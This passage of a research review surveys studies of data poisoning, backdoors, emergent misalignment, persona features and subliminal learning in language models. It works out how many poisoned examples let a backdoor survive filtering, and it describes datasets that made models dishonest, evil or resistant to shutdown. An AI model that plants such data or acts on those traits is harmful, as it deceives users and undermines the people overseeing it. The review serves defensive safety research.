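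It is less clear whether some poisoned examples matter more than others. Lelle attributes much of the variation near the threshold to which examples were chosen. But each random seed also set the initial LoRA weights and the data order, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. The four *SilentCall* runs varied even more despite using identical data, so the choice of examples need not be the explanation.

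### How much a filter would have to catch

A filter does not have to find every poisoned example to prevent a backdoor. It has to leave too few for the model to learn the behaviour. If an attacker plants N examples and m are known to be insufficient, the filter's *recall*, the share of poisoned examples it catches, must be at least

$$1-\frac{m}{N}$$

to bring the number down to m. In the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents worked and 100 did not. A filter would have to catch 150 of the 250, a recall of 60%, to leave 100. A lower recall might be enough, because they did not test any number between 100 and 250.

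The *SilentCall* results give a similar figure. If an attacker plants 2,000 examples and the backdoor needs at least 750, the filter must catch more than 62.5% of them (1,250). This is a cautious target, since some runs failed even with all 2,000 examples present.

These recall rates are modest only because the attacker planted two or three times as many examples as the backdoor needed. If the attacker planted 2,500 documents and 100 were too few to create the backdoor, the filter would need a recall of 96%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because a small number of poisoned documents can be enough. The arithmetic supports this when an attacker can plant many times more documents than the backdoor needs, but not when the attacker can plant only slightly more.

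An average recall of 60% would also leave little margin. If a filter had a 60% chance of catching each of 250 poisoned documents independently, an average of 100 would remain, with a standard deviation of about 8, so more than 100 would remain almost half the time. At 70% recall, an average of 75 would remain, and more than 100 would be very unlikely.

All of these calculations assume that the poisoned examples left after filtering are equally effective, but real filters tend to remove the ones that look most suspicious. If the examples a filter misses are unusually effective at teaching the backdoor, fewer of them may be enough, so the filter will need higher recall. Lower recall is sufficient if the most conspicuous examples are also the most effective. The experiments above varied the number of poisoned examples and did not test the effect of removing the most suspicious ones.

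### Whether one example can be enough

None of these studies shows a single example installing a backdoor in a fine-tuned language model that generates text. The smallest number with a large effect was five examples, which gave Lelle's 7B model a 58% success rate.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can install a backdoor with high probability in linear models and in a basic kind of neural network. The proof requires the attacker to give that example an unusually large numerical value in a direction that the clean data hardly use. Someone who can only add ordinary text to a fine-tuning dataset cannot do this freely, so the result does not carry over directly to fine-tuned language models. The paper also cites experiments in which one poisoned document backdoored a retriever,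 a model that finds relevant documents for a query, with success rates between 28% and 100%.

One example can also have a large effect on a language model without creating a backdoor. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) restores refusals in models that became less safe after fine-tuning on harmful examples, by training them on one safety example selected from 10,000 candidates. The models had already learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning, so the example only had to bring back an existing behaviour rather than teach them to respond to a trigger.

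## Whether all bad examples contribute equally to a harmful persona

The backdoor experiments leave it unclear whether some poisoned examples matter more than others. Paulo and colleagues tested this directly for emergent misalignment. They scored 5,900 pieces of bad career advice by their estimated influence on misaligned answers, then retrained an open model, OLMo 3 7B, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. They found that the bad examples were largely interchangeable but did not all have the same effect.

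### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

If every example contributed equally, leaving out any fifth of the dataset (1,180 examples) would have the same effect. Paulo and colleagues chose which examples to leave out in three ways: at random, by influence score, and by the WildGuard classifier's harmfulness rating.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
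| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rates most harmful | No significant change |
| 20% that WildGuard rates least harmful | About 47% |

The two removals based on influence scores differ by almost 15 percentage points, although both leave 4,720 pieces of bad advice. With 12 models per condition and 440 answers per model, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is about one point if the answers are independent. The true error is larger, but it would have to be several times larger to explain the gap.

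The same 44 questions served both to score the examples and to test the retrained models, so the scores might have picked out advice that happened to affect those particular questions. But rankings based on only 22 of the questions worked about as well on the full set. Rankings based on one type of question, such as those about worldview, also predicted misalignment on the other types, though slightly less well than on the matching type.

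Simpler ways of ranking the data did worse. An example's length and training loss predicted little or nothing about the effect of removing it. WildGuard's ratings predicted more, but generally less than the influence scores.

Paulo and colleagues repeated the test on ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All ten became misaligned when trained on the bad advice. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left a lower misalignment rate than removing the least influential fifth, though the gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo.

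### Training on a few hundred examples

Redundancy is easier to see when a model trains on a small part of the data. One pass through a random 5% of the career advice (295 examples, 19 training steps) produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on the whole dataset. If each example had contributed an equal, independent share of the 45 points, the 5% sample would have produced a rate of only 2.25%.

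The choice of examples still mattered. One selected 5% gave a rate of up to 60%, and another gave only 20%.

A single pass over 1% of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples for as many updates as a full training run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while the least influential 1% produced very little. So a group of 59 examples can be nearly sufficient for the persona but not necessary, since the model also becomes misaligned without them.

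Paulo and colleagues tested whether these results came only from a few unusually strong or weak examples by training separate models on each tenth of the influence ranking. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it. In between, the rate mostly fell with the predicted influence, though not at every step. The scores are therefore informative about the middle of the dataset as well as its extremes.

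### How a dataset can be both redundant and unequal

It may seem odd that 1,180 random examples are dispensable when some examples are clearly stronger than others. A class's average mark behaves in the same way. It hardly changes when a random fifth of the students leave, but it falls when the best fifth leave and rises when the worst fifth leave. Suppose each example i has a strength sᵢ and the misalignment rate after training on a set S is the average strength of its members:

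$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}s_i$$

This explains why deleting the weakest examples raised the rate, which could not happen if each bad example simply added a little misalignment.

If the rate is the average strength of the training examples, and removing the top fifth lowers it from 45% to 40%, then the top fifth has a strength of roughly 5 × 45 − 4 × 40 = 65%. Removing the bottom fifth raises the rate to 55%, which implies a strength of roughly 5 × 45 − 4 × 55 = 5%. Training on the strongest examples alone did give a rate of about 65%, but training on the least influential tenth gave perhaps 25% or 30%, far above 5%. Weak examples seem to lower the rate more when mixed with strong ones than their own effect would suggest.

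The average is therefore only a first approximation. It also doesn't apply to very small sets, where the model has too few training steps to learn much. Paulo and colleagues note that their scores cannot capture interactions between types of examples, and such an interaction may explain the mismatch at the bottom of the ranking.

### What makes an example influential

In one of the ten most influential examples, someone returning to customer service work after three years away asks how to explain the gap. The response recommends inventing a story about undercover work for an intelligence agency. In another, the response tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming that a certificate in typewriting would help.

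The ten least influential examples are milder. In one, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for advanced courses in agile methods, and the response suggests a free introduction for beginners. In another, the response tells a nurse moving into customer success management that a nursing background won't be very useful. This is poor advice, but a careless human adviser might give it.

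Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. An example's influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence scores. They conclude that they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

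Blatant wrongness cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that entire datasets of subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than datasets of obviously wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the grading. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the misalignment score excluded.

Influence also depends on the model. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement. Retraining confirmed this dependence, since scores from other models usually separated OLMo's strong and weak examples less well than OLMo's own scores did. Models from the same family did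 not clearly agree more than models from different families. A developer therefore could not expect one list of the most dangerous examples to work equally well for every model.

### Datasets that are half benign

Kowal and colleagues ran similar tests on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on each, and a judge scored how evil the model's answers were from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples lowered the evil score substantially in every case.

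Training on only the top 10–20% of a dataset could produce a much more evil model than training on all of it. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset scored about 1, while the one trained on the selected subset scored roughly ten times as high. These are averages of the judge's scores, not percentages of misaligned answers.

Kowal and colleagues take this as evidence that a small fraction of the data can account for most of the misalignment. The experiment is weaker evidence that some bad examples contribute more than others. Half the data was benign, so a good ranking can fill the top 10–20% entirely with bad examples, and removing the benign ones might be enough to explain the increase. Training a model on a random sample of the same size from the bad half would show how much the ranking adds. The insecure-code result also depends on the model, since Llama 3.1 8B did not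 become misaligned when trained on that dataset.

### The share of bad examples

Benign examples in a dataset matter because they can counteract bad ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75% insecure programs (4,500).

Most of the backdoors in the previous section needed far fewer bad examples, and adding clean data barely changed how many they needed. For a persona, clean data seems to matter a great deal. OLMo became fully misaligned after training on 295 pieces of bad career advice with no good advice mixed in, whereas 1,500 bad health answers mixed with 4,500 correct ones had only a mild effect on GPT-4o. This comparison is rough because the models, topics and graders all differed.

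The trigger probably accounts for the difference. In a backdoored dataset, it marks when the model should give the unwanted response, so ordinary examples without the trigger do not contradict the poisoned ones. In a mixture of good and bad health advice, nothing in the prompt indicates which kind of answer should follow, so the two kinds train the model in opposite directions. Good examples can have a strong effect. After GPT-4o had become misaligned from training on 6,000 insecure programs, training on about 120 secure ones suppressed the misalignment almost completely.

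Wang and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number and the share of bad examples rose together. Keeping 1,500 bad answers and varying the number of good ones would separate the effect of number from the effect of share. Wang and colleagues also warn that a 25% share is not a lower limit, since poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

Bad examples can also change a model before its measured misalignment rises. In GPT-4o, a feature associated with toxic characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data (300 examples) was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero.

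An average over many questions can also hide differences between them. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with helpful assistant replies and trained GPT-4o on the result. The average rate of misalignment rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share or appeared suddenly above a threshold. An example that looks redundant on average might still matter for one of those questions.

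### A persona the model already has

Wang and colleagues propose that bad advice about job interviews can replace bad advice about programming courses because both strengthen the same character, which the model learned in pre-training. Making that character more prominent is an efficient way to fit the training data because it raises the probability of thousands of bad answers at once. The character also has opinions about power and crime, which appear in answers to unrelated questions.

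To look for it, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has a direction in activation space. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then *steered* the original model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text.

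The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. Reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer, also produced emergent misalignment. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model must already have contained much of the character.

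The idea can be written as a simplified sum. Let p be the direction in the weights that strengthens the persona, and split the update from example i into a part along p and a remainder rᵢ that is specific to its topic:

$$\sum_i g_i = \Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)\,p + \sum_i r_i$$

Across examples, the parts of the updates that lie along the persona direction p add up, while the remainders point in many directions and partly cancel. Examples with the same component cᵢ along p can replace one another whatever their topics, and those with a larger cᵢ strengthen the persona more. As the persona strengthens, bad answers become more probable, so each further bad example produces a smaller update. Training on 5,900 examples therefore does not push the model twenty times as far as training on 295.

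This explanation requires the persona to exist before fine-tuning, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from throughout pre-training continue stories about an evil character and about a harmless one. They could extract an "evil" direction from the activations after only 0.22% of pre-training, and steering with it still made the finished chat model more evil. The direction later changed considerably, and its earliest version had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results.

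Paulo and colleagues measured unequal influence in the same model family, OLMo 3 7B, but the pre-training study did not fine-tune any model on bad advice. It shows that the direction existed before fine-tuning, but it does not show whether the advice pushed the model along it.

Kowal and colleagues partly tested that link with Concept Influence, which scores training examples against an "evil" direction. If bad examples act through a shared persona, these scores should predict the effect of removing them. They did so better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. But half of the data was benign, so a score could do well just by separating good examples from bad ones, which again limits the conclusion.

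### Why stories about villains are not enough

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona learned from the web, the web pages that feature such characters might strengthen it too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. They then looked for features that had become more active.

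Of 126 features that looked relevant from their descriptions, 25 caused misalignment when the researchers steered the original models with them. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to make an assistant play an "uncensored" or evil character, produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning that model. Features chosen at random from those that changed most almost never caused coherent misalignment, so the effect does not come from disturbing the activations in general.

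Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. Many of these were about villains, domination or abuse. When they fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features, that feature became more active, as expected, in 21 of 23 cases.

But the documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned up the text and paired each document with a suitable user prompt. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, with just under 10% incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0%, so both the subject matter and the question-and-answer format contributed.

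Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, a harmful answer from the assistant trains the model to answer users as a villain would, but a story about a villain does not. Two texts that activate the same feature equally may therefore have very different effects, which limits how far examples can replace one another.

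It isn't clear whether broad misalignment depends on the question-and-answer format of the training data or on the style of text written by a language model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give some reason to think it is the format. They trained models on chemistry answers that people had written on StackOverflow, and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers also caused some, though less, so bad content cannot explain the whole effect.

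### Objections to a single shared persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that one general persona cannot explain misalignment because it depends too closely on the training data. They changed the format of three datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, but kept the content. The medical advice became computer functions that returned the same wrong answers, and the insecure code became conversational advice. The misalignment rate fell in every case, by 52.5% on average.

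They also compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour in models trained on different datasets. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

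Two such directions can have low similarity and still share a part, because an average difference in activations can include everything about the answers that changed, such as a tendency to write code. The increase after removal is harder to explain with a single persona direction. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different combinations of features. For instance, models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in features for sarcasm, while models trained on subtly wrong advice showed more in a feature for understatement. Several overlapping personas fit these results better than one. Examples could then replace one another within a dataset of similar advice, as in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, but less easily across formats.

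Li and colleagues also tested models on 822 ordinary chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far its activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The greater the distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed almost no such relationship on average. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a general evil persona.

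That contrast varies considerably between models. For OLMo, the correlation was nearly the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). For Gemma 3, it was +0.69 with the instruction and −0.84 after fine-tuning. The distance effect itself is consistent, but it does not rule out personas, because training could strengthen a character most in situations that resemble the training data.

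Whether two situations count as similar seems to depend more on the task than on the topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each combination and tested it on all the others. Misalignment spread easily between topics, but was usually strongest when the test used the same task as the training data. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

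Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate this from the prompt alone, and prompts with higher ratings received more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

A separate experiment used a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, with one valid kind of answer labelled "aligned" and another "misaligned". Misalignment spread further across topics for tasks that the model had learned well. For the hardest task, the rate on other topics rose from about 7% to 15% when the share of misaligned answers in pre-training increased from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The same fine-tuning data can therefore have different effects depending on what the model learned earlier,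 which may be one reason why different bad advice is influential in different models.

These results suggest that an influence ranking might change if researchers tested summaries or critiques, since many of the 44 standard questions ask for advice. An earlier version of the work, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, attributes misalignment to interactions between the structure of the data, pre-training and the training method, rather than to isolated harmful examples. However, the experiments compare whole datasets and do not measure whether one bad example changes the effect of another. Testing that would require measuring how two groups of examples interact, such as bad advice and bad summaries.

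## Behaviours that no single example shows

An expert could pick out the wrong answers in a dataset of bad advice one by one. Other datasets change a model's behaviour even though every answer in them is correct, or is just a list of numbers. No single example in these datasets shows what the model will learn, so predicting it requires looking at the whole dataset.

### Old names for birds

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. According to Clarke and colleagues, who reused the dataset, the model took on a broad 19th-century persona. In a typical training example, the user asks for a kind of bird and the response is "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The answer is old-fashioned but contains nothing that a filter for dangerous content would remove.

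Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open-weight models. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on 600 requests answered with old bird names, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions showed the persona, though the rate rose sharply when the training data also included modern names. Small open models can learn such a persona from other data, however. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built many datasets of about 150 prompts and responses that made a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model respond as if it lived in the 19th century. Of these datasets, 85% had a detectable effect on all five other Qwen and Llama models the team tested.

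### How harmless facts add up

A single old name, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk", could come from a 19th-century naturalist, a historian, or a birdwatcher who grew up with an old book. But a modern birdwatcher who uses one outdated name will use the current name for most other birds, so very few modern speakers would use all 208 old names. If fine-tuning moves a model towards the kind of character who would give the training responses, as Marks and colleagues propose, the whole list should move it towards someone from Audubon's time.

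Bayes' rule describes how such evidence accumulates. For two possible speakers and n independent facts,

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\text{fact}_i\mid\text{19th-century speaker})}{P(\text{fact}_i\mid\text{modern speaker})}$$

Suppose each old name is twice as likely to come from the 19th-century speaker. One name then doubles the odds of that speaker, and twenty names multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule.

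How much any one name matters depends on the initial odds. If the two speakers start out equally likely, twenty names make the 19th-century speaker almost certain, and removing one lowers the probability by about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If the odds start at a million to one against the 19th-century speaker, twenty names bring the probability to 51%, and removing one lowers it by 17 percentage points, to 34%.

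Correlated facts provide less evidence than independent ones. Someone reading from an old field guide who gives one outdated name will probably give more, so the later names add little evidence. If the twenty names fell into five groups of four, and the first name in each group determined the other three, the odds would rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, instead of a million. The 600 examples that Clarke and colleagues used contain at most 208 different names, each paired with several wordings of the request, so they provide far fewer than 600 independent facts.

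A 19th-century persona and a narrow habit of giving old names for birds also predict the training responses equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore one for every name, and adding more names would not help tell them apart. Which one a model learns must then depend on the model and the training method, which may be why the same list affected GPT-4.1 so much more than the open models.

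### Passing on a preference through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, the training examples have no visible connection with the trait, whereas old bird names have at least some connection with the 19th century. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They keep only the responses that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same starting model, on about 10,000 of these examples without the cat prompt. When they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, it often names a cat far more frequently than before.

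The trait can also be harmful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on number sequences from a teacher with a malicious system prompt. The share of misaligned responses rose from zero to 29.5%.

The teacher and student usually have to start from the same model for a trait to pass between them. Cloud and colleagues proved that when they do, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The proof covers only one step and fine-tuning takes many, but experiments also indicate that the shared start matters. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers generate 40,000 sequences each. For each pairing of teacher and student, they trained the student on the 10,000 sequences that most favoured the trait, as measured by the student's own probabilities. The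 Qwen student gave misaligned responses 45.2% of the time when its malicious teacher was also Qwen, but at most 0.42% of the time when the teacher was Llama or Gemma.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student trained on those numbers learns a similar shift, because that is an easy way to reproduce the numbers, and so it also acquires the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations during data generation, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

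On this account, traits rarely pass between different models because the link between cats and particular numbers is an accident of one model's weights. Steering Qwen along its own trait directions made it better at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait, while steering OLMo along its equivalent directions made it worse at predicting them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, which suggests that the signal is carried by details of the weights that have no meaning of their own.

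Traits can sometimes pass from a teacher to a student with a different starting model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which this happened when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of topics.

### When the trait does not pass on

The effect is fragile even when the teacher and student start from the same model. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers when tested under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The system prompt had become a backdoor trigger, although nobody had intended to plant one and every training example used the same prompt.

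Some traits don't transfer at all. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals and found that the ones that transferred well were mostly those for which adding the teacher's direction to the original model also changed its stated preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the direction nor training on the numbers had any effect. Transfer also failed with plain stochastic gradient descent, because a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated each update. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, avoids this by scaling each weight's updates separately.

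Experiments that tuned the learning rate and used up to a million examples produced subliminal learning at every LoRA rank tested and with full fine-tuning. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed much more data, and repeating the original 10,000 examples was a poor substitute for adding new ones. These results show that Nief and colleagues went too far in calling the effect an artefact of LoRA, a conclusion they based on earlier experiments in which it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

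### A few tokens in each example

In 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues investigated which parts of the numbers carry the trait and identified *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these tokens from the student during fine-tuning eliminated the effect. Schrodi and colleagues also found that students still learned the trait when they trained only on tokens that weren't linked to particular animals in the model's vocabulary. This counts against the theory that such links transmit the trait, with an increase in the probability of "087" also making "owl" more likely.

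Divergence tokens seem to be rare. *Imprinting* (2026) compares a harm-avoiding teacher with a harm-accepting one, and divergence tokens make up about 2% of the positions in their responses. These tokens differed between the two teachers. For the harm-avoiding teacher, they were concentrated among function words such as "the" and "of", which few people would associate with a moral outlook.

If the 2% figure also held for number lists of 50 tokens, each list would contain one divergence token on average, and 10,000 lists would contain about 10,000. Nearly every example would carry some of the signal, in very few of its tokens. Hiding those tokens would stop the model from learning the trait, while deleting 2% of the examples would leave 98% of the signal in place. This arithmetic is only suggestive, because the 2% figure comes from different teachers and a different kind of response.

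Liu and colleagues measured how strongly whole examples favour a trait. Their *preference gap* for a response r to a prompt p is

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid \text{trait prompt},p)-\log P(r\mid \text{neutral prompt},p)$$

with the second term averaged over several neutral prompts. With a single neutral prompt, this is the logarithm of the ratio in the bird calculation, so adding up the gaps is the same as multiplying the odds. Responses from the biased teacher have a positive gap on average, but individual ones may favour the neutral prompt.

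An example's gap correlated only weakly with how far one training step on that example moved the student towards the trait (0.05 to 0.27 across two models and two traits). Liu and colleagues then sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated much more strongly with its student's total movement (0.77 to 0.85).

They interpret this as small pushes accumulating over training. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, since averaging over a group removes noise and would raise the correlation even if nothing special happened during training. An intervention provides better evidence. When they penalised movement along the trait direction during training, the share of misaligned responses fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on the number task. So the accumulated movement appears to cause much of the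 behaviour, even though the effect of any one example is nearly unpredictable.

### Why so many examples are needed

Subliminal learning might need thousands of number sequences because each contains too little information about the trait, or because the information is noisy. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. The teacher was a model with a known vector added to its activations, and the student had to learn that vector from the teacher's numbers. One student saw only the tokens the teacher chose, as in ordinary fine-tuning, while another saw the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at the same positions.

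The student that saw the teacher's probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences. The student that saw only the chosen tokens was still well short of that after tens of thousands. The small dataset therefore contained enough information to identify the trait, but the randomness of the teacher's choices held the second student back. Similarly, it takes a great many rolls to detect that a die is slightly loaded if you haven't been told the odds.

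The noise does the most damage in directions that barely affect the numbers. If λ measures how strongly a component of the vector influences the teacher's number choices, and N is the number of training tokens, then training to completion leaves an error in that component with a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

Components with a small λ are hard to learn. Doubling the data halves the variance, but training for longer on the same data doesn't help. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew, while with 8,000 sequences it kept falling until update 880.

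New responses to the same 500 prompts worked as well as responses to new prompts. The examples were redundant in the sense that it hardly mattered which ones the student was trained on, but it still needed more independent samples from the teacher. Chen and colleagues caution that a student trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning learns something more complicated than one vector, so the explanation may not apply unchanged.

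### Predicting side effects by reading the dataset

Even if no single example reveals the behaviour, a reader might still recognise it by considering many examples together. Ye and colleagues tested this on a large scale. As motivation, they cite a real case in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect people noticed only after release.

Researchers chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving and acting distressed, and searched for datasets that cause them unexpectedly. A dataset had to raise the behaviour's rate in Qwen3 1.7B, and they favoured datasets that resembled ordinary fine-tuning data and whose effects language models failed to predict. Some methods improved descriptions of datasets over many generations or trained a model to write the examples. Others used a teacher model that showed the behaviour to rewrite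 or select existing data. Of 9,119 candidate datasets, 6,575 still raised the behaviour's rate when a stronger judge rescored the answers.

One of these datasets consists of everyday questions with answers unrelated to distress. A model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the dataset and chose from a list of the eight behaviours, and all three chose the wrong one.

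That happened for 20% of the whole collection. In an open-ended version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed four possible side effects, and for 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched. The search had selected these datasets partly for being hard to predict, so the failure rates don't estimate how often a reader would miss side effects in ordinary data.

Ye and colleagues also recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets. They saw ten of each dataset's 150 examples and could open the rest. Most datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours, so there are two ways to count a correct answer.

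| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. The model's 86% overstates its ability, because when it missed the intended behaviour it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67% and beaten the researchers. The 57% figure is more informative, and is still more than four times the chance rate, so reading a dataset as a whole does help a strong model. Larger models were not always better at it. None of these figures comes from a reader restricted to one example at a time, so we don't know how much better reading the whole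 dataset is than reading that way.

The reader may have missed some effects because they were partly luck, which nobody can predict. Ye and colleagues report that when they repeated the training, certain datasets did not reproduce their side effect. The results across models are consistent with this explanation. Of the datasets whose effect the GPT-5.6 models predicted correctly, 84% also affected all five other models, compared with 53% of those that all three GPT-5.6 models missed. The missed datasets could include more flukes, or more effects specific to one model.

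### Recovering the hidden prompt

Number sequences are harder still, because there is nothing in them for a reader to understand. Hu and colleagues used the starting model itself as the instrument. They looked for the system prompt that makes the whole dataset most probable, which means minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log P(y_i\mid x_i,s)$$

over possible system prompts s, where xᵢ is a request for numbers and yᵢ the teacher's response. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, the prompt that the teacher actually had gives the lowest value. Each list favours the true prompt only slightly, as each bird name favours the 19th century, but 10,000 lists together can identify it.

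SALVE first finds a *soft prompt*, because searching through all possible texts is impractical. A soft prompt is 128 vectors that replace the words in a system prompt and that gradients can adjust directly. SALVE then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model writes several candidate sentences, SALVE keeps those that best predict a batch of 256 training examples, and the model continues writing from them.

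Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on each of four datasets, generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of the 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. They also showed training examples to GPT-5.4 mini, which proposed prompts over many rounds and received a score for each. It never named the animal in 20 runs. One prompt it proposed for the cat data described a strict solver of number puzzles, which fairly summarises how the examples look.

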